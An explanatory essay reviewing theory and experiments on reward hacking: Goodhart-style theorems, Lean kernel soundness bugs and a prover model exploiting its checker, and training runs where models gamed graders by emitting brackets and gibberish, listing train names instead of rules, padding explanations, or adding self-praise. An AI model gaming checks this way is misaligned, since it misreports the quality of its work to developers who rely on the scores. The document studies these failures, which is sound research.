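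Checking that a formal statement means the right thing takes judgement, which the kernel was supposed to make unnecessary. On a set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. When *LongCat-Flash-Prover* translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, an AI judge decides whether each translation is faithful, so the trusted base for those tasks includes a language model as well as the kernel.

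The gap tends to be wider for software than for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can check that line without understanding the proof. The company from the earlier example would have to state everything it wants from its database, including what should happen when two customers write to the same record or the power fails halfway through. That statement could be long enough to contain many errors.

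Gopinathan's *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is about compressing data and then decompressing it. Gopinathan found two faults, both outside what the proofs covered. The first let an attacker halt the program, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The proofs remained valid, and Gopinathan found no errors in the code they covered.

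### How much the kernel faults count against simple metrics

The Collatz case weakens the claim that people can make a small checker safe by reading it. Lean's kernel was public and had attentive expert users, yet the fault survived until a person with an AI model exploited it. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault because its developers had carried over the official kernel's handling of inductive types. This kind of failure can also be abrupt, since every verdict can be correct until somebody finds a soundness bug, after which the kernel can accept anything.

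But the repair was much easier than it would be for most metrics. Anyone can run a small proof of False and see that something is wrong, so nobody had to argue about it, as they might about an engineer's review or an AI judge's score. The developers could also locate the missing check and add it within an hour. People can then recheck their old work, which a company can't do in the same way with a year of human judgements. They keep their proofs, so they can run the repaired kernel on all of them, and any that relied on the fault will fail.

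Rechecking helps less when a model is in training, because the faulty reward has already shaped the model by the time its developers repair the checker. They also have to return to an earlier version of the model, as Meituan's team did when they went back to step 80.

De Moura concludes that the fault was in Lean's implementation, not its underlying theory. He also argues that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent checkers. Each extra checker adds less protection if it shares faults with the others, as lean4lean did with the official kernel.

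Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew attention to the kernel's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He declined to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and wrote that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". The question in his title is directly relevant to the Collatz fault. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, whereas in Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel builds them from simpler rules. A mistake in that code should cause a definition to fail rather than allow a proof of False. Lean's checker is therefore larger than it has to be, though it is still small. Moving features out of it takes more work and can be slower, because the outside code has to supply a justification for every step for the kernel to check.

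The one-hour repair is less reassuring when the optimiser is far more capable than the people measuring it. The repair came within an hour of Gopinathan's report, but that report came three days after Kumar had published the disproof. People examined the disproof closely because hardly anyone would believe that a famous conjecture had fallen so suddenly. They would have had little reason to examine a dull, plausible lemma that relied on the same trick. An optimiser that acted to preserve its reward wouldn't publish a proof of False, and it might use the fault only for statements that everyone already expected to be true.

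*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that AI agents will learn to hack formal tools if they have to get past them in training and the tools aren't robust. It also raises the concern that a model trained to beat both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitoring could fool many people. The evidence so far supports only part of this. In the July cases, people found the kernel faults with help from AI. LongCat-Flash-Prover did learn to beat its checker, but by exploiting the software around the kernel. It may have done so because that software was easier to get past, in which case repairing the software would leave the kernel as the next target.

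## The argument that every finite metric is eventually gamed

The argument that every finite metric is eventually gamed starts from the fact that most metrics omit something their users want, though a proof checker comes unusually close to measuring everything. The argument depends on two claims. The first is that an optimiser will neglect whatever the metric omits. The second is that this neglect gets worse as the optimiser becomes more capable, until the metric is useless or harmful. Economists have good support for the first claim, but the second needs extra assumptions, which hold in some settings and fail in others.

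### Effort moves to what the metric measures

Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts assumed that a company wants only the output it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had already studied employers who also want things they can't measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they can teach the basic skills in the tests. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality, or worn-out machines.

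A bonus for one task can draw effort away from others because tasks compete for the same time and attention. Suppose an extra unit of basic skills and an extra unit of creative thinking are each worth 10 to the school. If each extra unit of basic skills a bonus produces displaces 0.6 units of creative thinking, the school gains only 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus is then 4 per unit, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

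A fixed fee is sometimes better than any bonus for measured performance. Suppose a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, and a house built without any attention to detail is worthless to her. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all his effort into speed and leaves her with a worthless house.

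The metric ruins the result at once here only because the neglected task is essential and the builder has no preference of his own between the tasks. If he took some pride in detail, a small bonus might do little damage. A model in training also can't be given the equivalent of a fixed fee, because it learns nothing from a constant reward.

### Wang and Huang's proof

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

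- The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, such as a database's speed and security.
- The metric has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the metric.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computing time.
- Each tool that the agent can use adds new qualities, and so do many pairs of tools.

The true value of the work is a weighted sum of its qualities, where w is the weight of each one. More effort always improves a quality, but by less and less. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

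- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the metric measures
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it doesn't measure

Here r is the weight of the quality in the metric. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour and the goal itself doesn't. Proposition 1 states that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, and it follows in three steps:

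1. Divide each effective weight by the true weight. The ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one, so unmeasured qualities have lost the most weight.
2. The agent shifts effort until one more unit would bring the same weighted gain everywhere. If an unmeasured quality still got more effort than in the best split, every other quality would have to get more as well.
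3. The total would then exceed the budget. So unmeasured qualities get less than in the best split, and the work is worth less than it could be.

The loss disappears only in special cases, for example if even the best split would put no effort into the unmeasured qualities.

Take two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The metric measures only the first, with a reward weight of 1. The effective weights are then 1 and 1 − λ, and the agent divides its effort in proportion to their squares:

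| Alignment gap | Effort on the measured and unmeasured quality | Value with a budget of 1 | Value with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best split) | 50% and 50% | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80% and 20% | 1.34 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99% and 1% | 1.09 | 10.9 |

The table shows distortion but no collapse in value. Multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies every value by ten, so even if the alignment gap grew from 0.5 to 0.9 at the same time, the value would rise from 1.34 to 10.9. An agent that ignored the second quality would still reach 71% of the best value.

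A collapse cannot occur under Proposition 1, because a larger budget never reduces the effort an agent puts into any quality. In this model, effort always produces real quality, and the worst an agent can do to a quality is to put no effort into it. The proposition therefore covers omission but not false acceptance or tampering.

Wang and Huang call the ratio in the first step a distortion index and suggest computing it before deployment to predict faults such as flattery or needlessly long answers. Developers can compute it only for qualities they have thought to list. A measured quality can also have an index below 1, which Wang and Huang take as a sign of too little effort, when it is getting too much. If the reward weight in the example were 0.9 and the gap 0.5, the measured quality would have an index of 0.95 but get 78% of the effort, compared with the ideal 50%.

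Wang and Huang also claim that giving agents more tools makes gaming worse without bound. If each tool adds at least one quality and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. A company that can check only five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This is a real difficulty for anyone who evaluates agents, although Wang and Huang accept that the number of qualities depends on how an analyst divides them up.

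However, Proposition 1 doesn't establish that lower coverage means a greater loss, and in the example the loss can shrink. If there is still one measured quality, a gap of 0.9 and a budget of 1, but 99 unmeasured qualities of equal value, the agent achieves a value of 7.7 against a best of 10. With 999, it achieves 30.4 against 31.6, so coverage falls tenfold while the loss roughly halves. This happens because the agent still cares a little about each unmeasured quality, and together these small concerns outweigh the score. An agent that cared only about the score would achieve just 1 out of 31.6. The harm from omitting qualities therefore depends heavily on what the optimiser wants besides the score.

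### Whether one overall score measures only one thing

Wang and Huang argue that a company can't solve the problem of omissions by having an AI judge give the whole database a single overall score. However complex the judge is, they say, a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves every other dimension uncontrolled.

But the goal in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If the judge could report exactly that sum, an agent that cared only about the score in the two-quality example would divide its effort equally and reach the full 1.41. It could still trade a little speed for a little security without changing its score, but this wouldn't change the true value either, so the company would have no reason to object.

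Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much, and one number can respond to all of them. A perfect overall score has fewer dimensions than quality does, so it satisfies Wang and Huang's second axiom, yet it causes no distortion. Their proof also needs the assumption, built into the effective weights, that the metric ignores some qualities completely. Most real metrics do, including AI judges that can't see how a database behaves under load, but a finite metric doesn't have to. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns how much information the designers must convey about their goal, not how many numbers the metric reports.

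### When a simplified reward is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a metric can differ from the goal and still be safe to optimise. It calls a metric hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the score but lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If she rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the metric is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher score is worth less to her. If she rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning it than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though she would prefer those two cleaned. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, she can safely round their values and reward them equally, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together would then score more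 than the kitchen but be worth less.

Roughly, an omission is safe if everything the metric leaves out is worth no more in total than any single thing it includes. This also depends on the robot having only eight fixed options. Suppose it can also clean rooms with some probability, and the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 on average, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. This reward, which was safe before, is now hackable because the less valuable option scores higher.

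Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. If the agent can vary its policy continuously in every direction, any metric that distinguishes between policies is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as the goal does. In the proof, the average score and the average true value are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each can be drawn as a set of parallel contour lines. If the two sets of lines cross, some policies near the crossing point have a higher score but a lower true value than others. The result applies even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

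A safe metric that differs from the goal does exist if the agent has a finite list of policies and those policies differ in more than one direction, measured by how often they take each action. The requirement about direction comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects a condition in this second theorem. With only two policies, for instance, a metric can only rank them as the goal does, reverse them or treat them as equal, so no useful alternative remains. Even a longer list may leave little room for simplification. In one environment with four fixed policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward could treat only one particular pair as equal without making all four equal.

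A metric can be hackable and still lead the robot to do what its owner wants. Suppose she values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot with 1, 1 and 0.99 for cleaning them. If the robot can choose at random, this metric is hackable, yet the robot gets its highest score by cleaning all three rooms, as she wants. A more capable robot would be more likely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable metric won't necessarily be hacked, and that their definition includes harmless cases, such as valuable behaviour that scores badly and that the optimiser will probably never find.

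### Goods that an optimiser can use up

In Wang and Huang's model, the least effort a neglected quality can receive is zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser that can also run down good things that already exist. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on a shared resource, but the metric covers only some of them.

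If the optimiser settles at the highest possible score, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the optimiser could give up more of that attribute to raise the score. The harm depends on how low those levels are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommendation platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the platform optimises only for revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1 compared with a possible 20. If it had started with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, optimisation would reduce its total from 16 to 14.1, which is a loss but not a ruinous one.

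Ruin requires an attribute that can fall much further. Suppose the company's agent can trade the safety of the stored data, s₂, for speed, s₁, one for one. The value to the company is 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), so each gain matters less than the one before it and each loss matters more. The company scores only speed:

| Speed | Safety | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
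| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146 |

The value improves at first, then falls faster and faster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when the value must eventually fall below any level one cares to name:

- The optimiser can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad.
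- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.
- The optimiser keeps pushing towards the highest possible score.

A metric that omits one such attribute is enough, even if it measures the other 99. Whether the third condition holds for the company's database depends on what the agent can access. An agent that puts no effort into backups fails to create any, while one that deletes existing backups to save space uses up something the company already had. The company can limit that loss by keeping copies where the agent can't delete them.

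Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that gaming can be avoided under some conditions. If the optimiser leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged, a metric that values the measured attributes correctly rises only when true value does. People can also replace the metric at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the optimiser could do great damage for a tiny gain before the next update. But if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can make steady progress by always measuring what they currently care about most. Combining both methods lets them reach the best possible state with only two attributes in the metric at a time, provided they keep choosing the right two.

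These remedies become less reliable as the optimiser becomes more capable. It may change the world faster than people can react, and it may be able to stop them from changing the metric.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even when a metric omits nothing, its score can differ from the true value by some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong optimisation depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Enormous errors practically never occur if the errors follow a bell curve, which has a light tail, but they occur often enough to matter if the distribution has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

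In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider what happens when somebody keeps only the results that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. Suppose the company generates a vast number of databases, and the errors in its scores are independent of the databases' true quality. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one, the average quality of the databases it keeps falls back to the average of all of them, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the databases it keeps rises without limit.

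The heavy tail makes selection useless, but the company still ends up with an average database, not a terrible one. This result is therefore weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, despite the paper's title.

Developers often try to limit gaming by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which grows when the model often does things it originally did very rarely. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score have a heavy tail. Suppose a model learns to produce answers whose scores are too high by more than 1,000 in 1% of cases, which adds at least 10 to its average score. If the original chance of an error above x was 1/x³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If it was e^(−x), a light tail, the divergence is about 10. With the heavy tail, larger but rarer errors can produce the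 same gain with arbitrarily little drift, so the penalty hardly restrains the model.

Light-tailed errors are safe only under further conditions. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard bell curve with a mean of 0. The metric is exact except for values between −1 and 1, where its errors follow a bell curve with twice the spread. Among results that score above 6, overrated ordinary ones outnumber truly excellent ones by more than a million to one. The average true value of the selected results never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. This average approaches 1 as the threshold rises, although the paper gives the limit as 0, because ordinary results with values close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass. A reviewer who recognises excellent and terrible programs but sometimes badly overrates ordinary ones would cause the same problem.

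*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which heavy-tailed errors depend on the true value. In this case, strong optimisation drives the true value towards zero, which is the strong form of the law. The value falls faster when the errors' tail is somewhat less heavy, so tail weight alone is a poor guide to safety.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores also found no score large enough to defeat the penalty. The models were small, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so a better optimiser might find texts that this search missed. The researchers also suspect that errors in practice depend on true value, which could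 explain why others have measured declines in true quality during training.

A score with a fixed maximum can't have a heavy tail, so a metric like the company's twenty tests avoids this failure, but its users still have to worry about how many passing programs are worthless. Limiting a score can also hide differences that matter. For example, if developers limit the reward of an agent that trades shares, all losses beyond the limit count the same, however large they are.

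### Agents that degrade the evaluation

The theorems so far leave the metric fixed. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that can make evaluation less accurate, either because its work is too complex to check or because it deliberately spends effort on confusing the evaluators. They offer two conjectures about such agents and say plainly that they haven't proved them:

- Above some level of capability, the agent starts to spend effort on degrading the evaluation.
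- Just above that level, the true value of its work may fall as it becomes more capable.

The first conjecture relies on real work having diminishing returns. In the square-root example, one more unit of effort on a single quality adds about 0.5 to the score at a budget of 1, but only 0.05 at a budget of 100. If a unit of effort spent confusing the evaluators always adds 0.1, the agent starts to confuse them once its budget exceeds 25.

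In this simple version, true value stops growing at 5 but doesn't fall, because the agent keeps spending 25 units on real work. True value would fall only if confusion became more rewarding as the budget grew, or if it freed the agent from criteria it had previously met. Wang and Huang assume the first condition in their partial analysis. They don't prove that the benefit of manipulation overtakes its cost only once, and even their second conjecture predicts a dip near the threshold rather than eventual ruin.

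They also assume that the evaluation never covers the work better as the agent becomes more capable, and they expect it to get worse in practice. This is plausible for a hurried engineer who has to review ever larger programs. It is less plausible for a proof checker, which applies the same rules to a proof of ten lines or ten million. A more capable agent is dangerous there because it is more likely to find an existing fault.

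### Whether the results favour richer measures

Under unlimited optimisation, these results count against simple and richer metrics alike. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether a metric omits one attribute or fifty, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any metric that ranks policies differently from the goal. Neither theorem gives the capability at which value starts to fall or compares how fast it falls under different metrics, so neither supports the claim that richer metrics fail more gradually.

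At moderate levels of optimisation, Wang and Huang's model gives some support to measuring more, but only if the new criteria are sound. With a gap of 0.9, the agent in the two-quality example produces a value of 1.09. If the company adds a crude measure of the second quality and gives it half the weight it deserves, the value rises to 1.36, close to the best possible 1.41. If it instead adds a criterion that the agent can satisfy only by worthless effort, such as writing long comments to impress a reviewer, and gives it a weight of 1, the value drops to 0.82 because the agent takes effort away from real work.

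The results on heavy tails show a similar problem with adding up scores. If one reviewer's ratings have heavy-tailed errors and the other scores have independent, light-tailed errors, the total still has heavy-tailed errors. Including twenty sound tests won't stop the highest totals from going to the programs that reviewer overrated most. A richer measure can avoid this if the company limits how many points each source can contribute.

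Several remedies in this research have little to do with the number of criteria. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that a strong incentive for one doesn't draw effort from the other. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the system optimises. A company could do this by denying its agent access to the live database, or by stopping the search once a program is good enough, but such limits protect a metric only as long as the company can enforce them.

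## What happens when AI models are trained against simple and richer graders

The theorems do not show how quickly a real model finds the faults in a grader or how much harm follows. Researchers can measure both by training a model against one grader while also scoring it with a more reliable grader that has no influence on the training. If the first score rises while the second falls, the model is probably gaming the first grader. Most of these experiments use small models, but their graders range from a short program to an AI judge that applies a long list of criteria.

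### Programs, judges and rubrics as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program checks each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which turns each answer's reward R into an advantage, (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If two of eight answers pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

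Only differences in the scores a grader gives to answers to the same question matter. Overrating every answer equally does no harm, but scoring a worse answer above a better one trains the model to favour the worse answer.

For many tasks, such as giving medical advice, no program can check the answers. Developers can instead use a learned judge, a language model that scores each answer. For a richer measure, they can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3, its reward is 0.7.

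### Rules and AI judges in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares both kinds of grader on mathematics problems with known answers. Its rule-based verifiers use hand-written rules to decide whether a model's final answer matches the reference. The answers they accepted were correct at least about 99% of the time, but they also rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. One rejected answer was 45° when the reference was π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, which is the same quantity.

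The simplest of the three verifiers marked 14% of correct answers wrong on average, and the other two marked 7 to 8% wrong. On a broader set of science questions, the three missed between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They missed more when the model was stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match. The metric therefore resists gaming by a more capable optimiser, but increasingly undercounts its correct work.

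To recover some of that credit, the researchers passed every answer that the rules rejected to a small AI judge. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a model trained with the rules alone. The researchers then tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

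Training went worse with this better judge. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o, the reference, marked fewer and fewer answers correct. The model had learned to output single brackets and meaningless text, which the judge accepted. Its best benchmark average was 55.6%, barely above the result of training with rules alone, and on a harder set of problems it scored lower than with rules alone (55.5% against 58.7%). On science questions it ended slightly below the untrained model.

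Testing the judge on ordinary answers hadn't revealed the flaw, because real attempts to solve a problem don't consist of a bracket. The researchers therefore attacked a range of judges with 13 kinds of trick. The untuned judge accepted wrong answers made of empty symbols 24% of the time, even though the model in training had never exploited this. They suspect the model wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the good result with that judge depended partly on the model's limits.

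One AI judge withstood having a model trained against it. It gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, so a misleading answer had no chain of reasoning to steer. The average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This is a single run, but it suggests that a learned judge can be hard to game if it has a narrow task and a narrow way of answering.

### A stricter check that is still mechanical

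A program can also accept the wrong kind of answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones were travelling east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program applied each proposed rule to the trains and accepted any that sorted them all correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. Such a list sorts the given trains perfectly but is useless for any other train. GPT-5 once disguised its list as a rule that a train goes east if it has any one of several individually named cars.

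The researchers caught these lists with a second mechanical check. A program renamed every train and car, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails.

Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which had been trained with verifiable rewards, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which hadn't, produced none. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause. To isolate it, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training with the original check and kept widening, but it stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward.

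This result supports the defenders of simple metrics, since the repair was easy and public and needed no judgement. But the repair removes only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still describe each eastbound train in full and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, and it would be almost as useless as the list. A limit on length would rule it out, but would add another criterion.

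### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's level of authorisation. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The program can identify those features by checking every combination.

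The true reward is mainly an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall R is the share of necessary features that the model cited. If three features decided the case and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, P is 3/8 = 0.375, R is 1 and the score is about 0.55.

The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against seven kinds of faulty verifier. Its true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs:

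| What the verifier rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Only the correct decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| The exact reward, but misreading 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| The same, but misreading 30% | 0.641 |
| The exact reward for an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
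| The exact reward, but confusing similar features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| The exact reward, with an AI judge identifying the cited features | 0.865 |

The model clearly gamed the check on whether it had cited enough features. Citing an extra feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. After the first of the two runs, the faulty verifier's score on unseen cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

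The simplest verifier failed for a different reason. It scored only the decision, which the model nearly always got right, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the model's answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing. The explanations, which weren't scored, didn't improve.

The outdated policy did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. The AI judge did no measurable harm either, although the researchers had informally expected the model to game it. The judge had done well when they tested how well each verifier ranked explanations. However, they did only one training run against an AI judge.

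In this experiment, whether a verifier overrated or underrated explanations mattered more than how many criteria it used. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. When a verifier overrates a habit, the model can learn to produce it, whereas underrating mostly leaves good answers unrewarded. In a repeat with different software the ratio was 3.2, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5.

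The size of the harm was much less consistent. In ten further runs against the check for sufficient features, the true score always ended lower than it did with the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven runs. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for it.

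### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some faulty graders do hardly any damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short programming tasks from a widely used collection. Half the runs used the collection's own tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, and the other half used a later set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analysis method before collecting the data.

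The models trained on the short test suites earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than the others and did only 0.2 points worse on unseen tasks. Zhang could rule out, with 95% confidence, a difference larger than about 0.75 points on those tasks. Both groups improved on the models they started from. A developer who looked only at the reward would have overestimated how much the models trained on short test suites had improved.

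Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that earned a reward from the three-test suite but failed the hundred-test one. Only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the longer suite, such as tests that rejected correct programs or used invalid inputs. The first estimate was 69%, but it fell as Zhang found more of these faults.

The reward formula helps explain why the harm was so small. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour it when a group of answers to the same question contains both. Only 12 to 14% of the groups with a passing program had no correct program among those that passed. Padding the explanations, by contrast, was an easier way to get a high score than choosing the right features. Gaming is likely to spread when it earns more reward than honest work or is easier, and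 these wrong programs were mostly honest mistakes.

The models already made most of the same mistakes before training. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow over 400 training steps. A follow-up over 800 steps in two other model families found no growth either, but only one of those families had enough data to make the null result convincing. Zhang also checked whether training hurt performance on unseen tasks with leaky short suites. One family did 1.6 points worse on these tasks and another did 1.4 points better, so there was no reliable pattern.

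These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. They may have been too small to find the shortcuts that a larger model would use. Short programs also have fewer parts that a model can neglect, as the gap between visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench* showed.

### Rubrics under training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The model never saw the rubrics used to grade its answers and learned about them only through its rewards. A weak AI judge applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger one in others. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

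At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The training reward under the weak judge kept rising in both fields, although the panel's score levelled off.

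Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted related claims in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge didn't solve the other problem, the rubrics themselves. After training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual accuracy and 2.9 lower for conciseness, and they were almost three times as long.

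With about 26 criteria per question, the rubrics could look complete, but they too left out much of what can make an answer bad. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. A person can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be false, bloated or beside the point.

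However, the judges in the comparison without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and count false claims, both of which the rubrics neglected. The result therefore shows that the rubrics missed qualities the researchers thought important. It doesn't show that an overall judgement resists gaming better, because nobody trained a model against that judgement.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in a judge to study how a model discovers them. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It generally did so sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature, because training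 then reinforced the feature along with the quality of the answers. This makes gaming hard to spot early on, when the model is also improving. In the worst medical case, self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, below both the 42.8 it started from and the 47.4 it reached when trained without the planted bias.

### Whether rubrics fail gradually

The rubric experiments also test the claim that richer measures degrade gracefully. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much to use. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% in roughly 400 steps.

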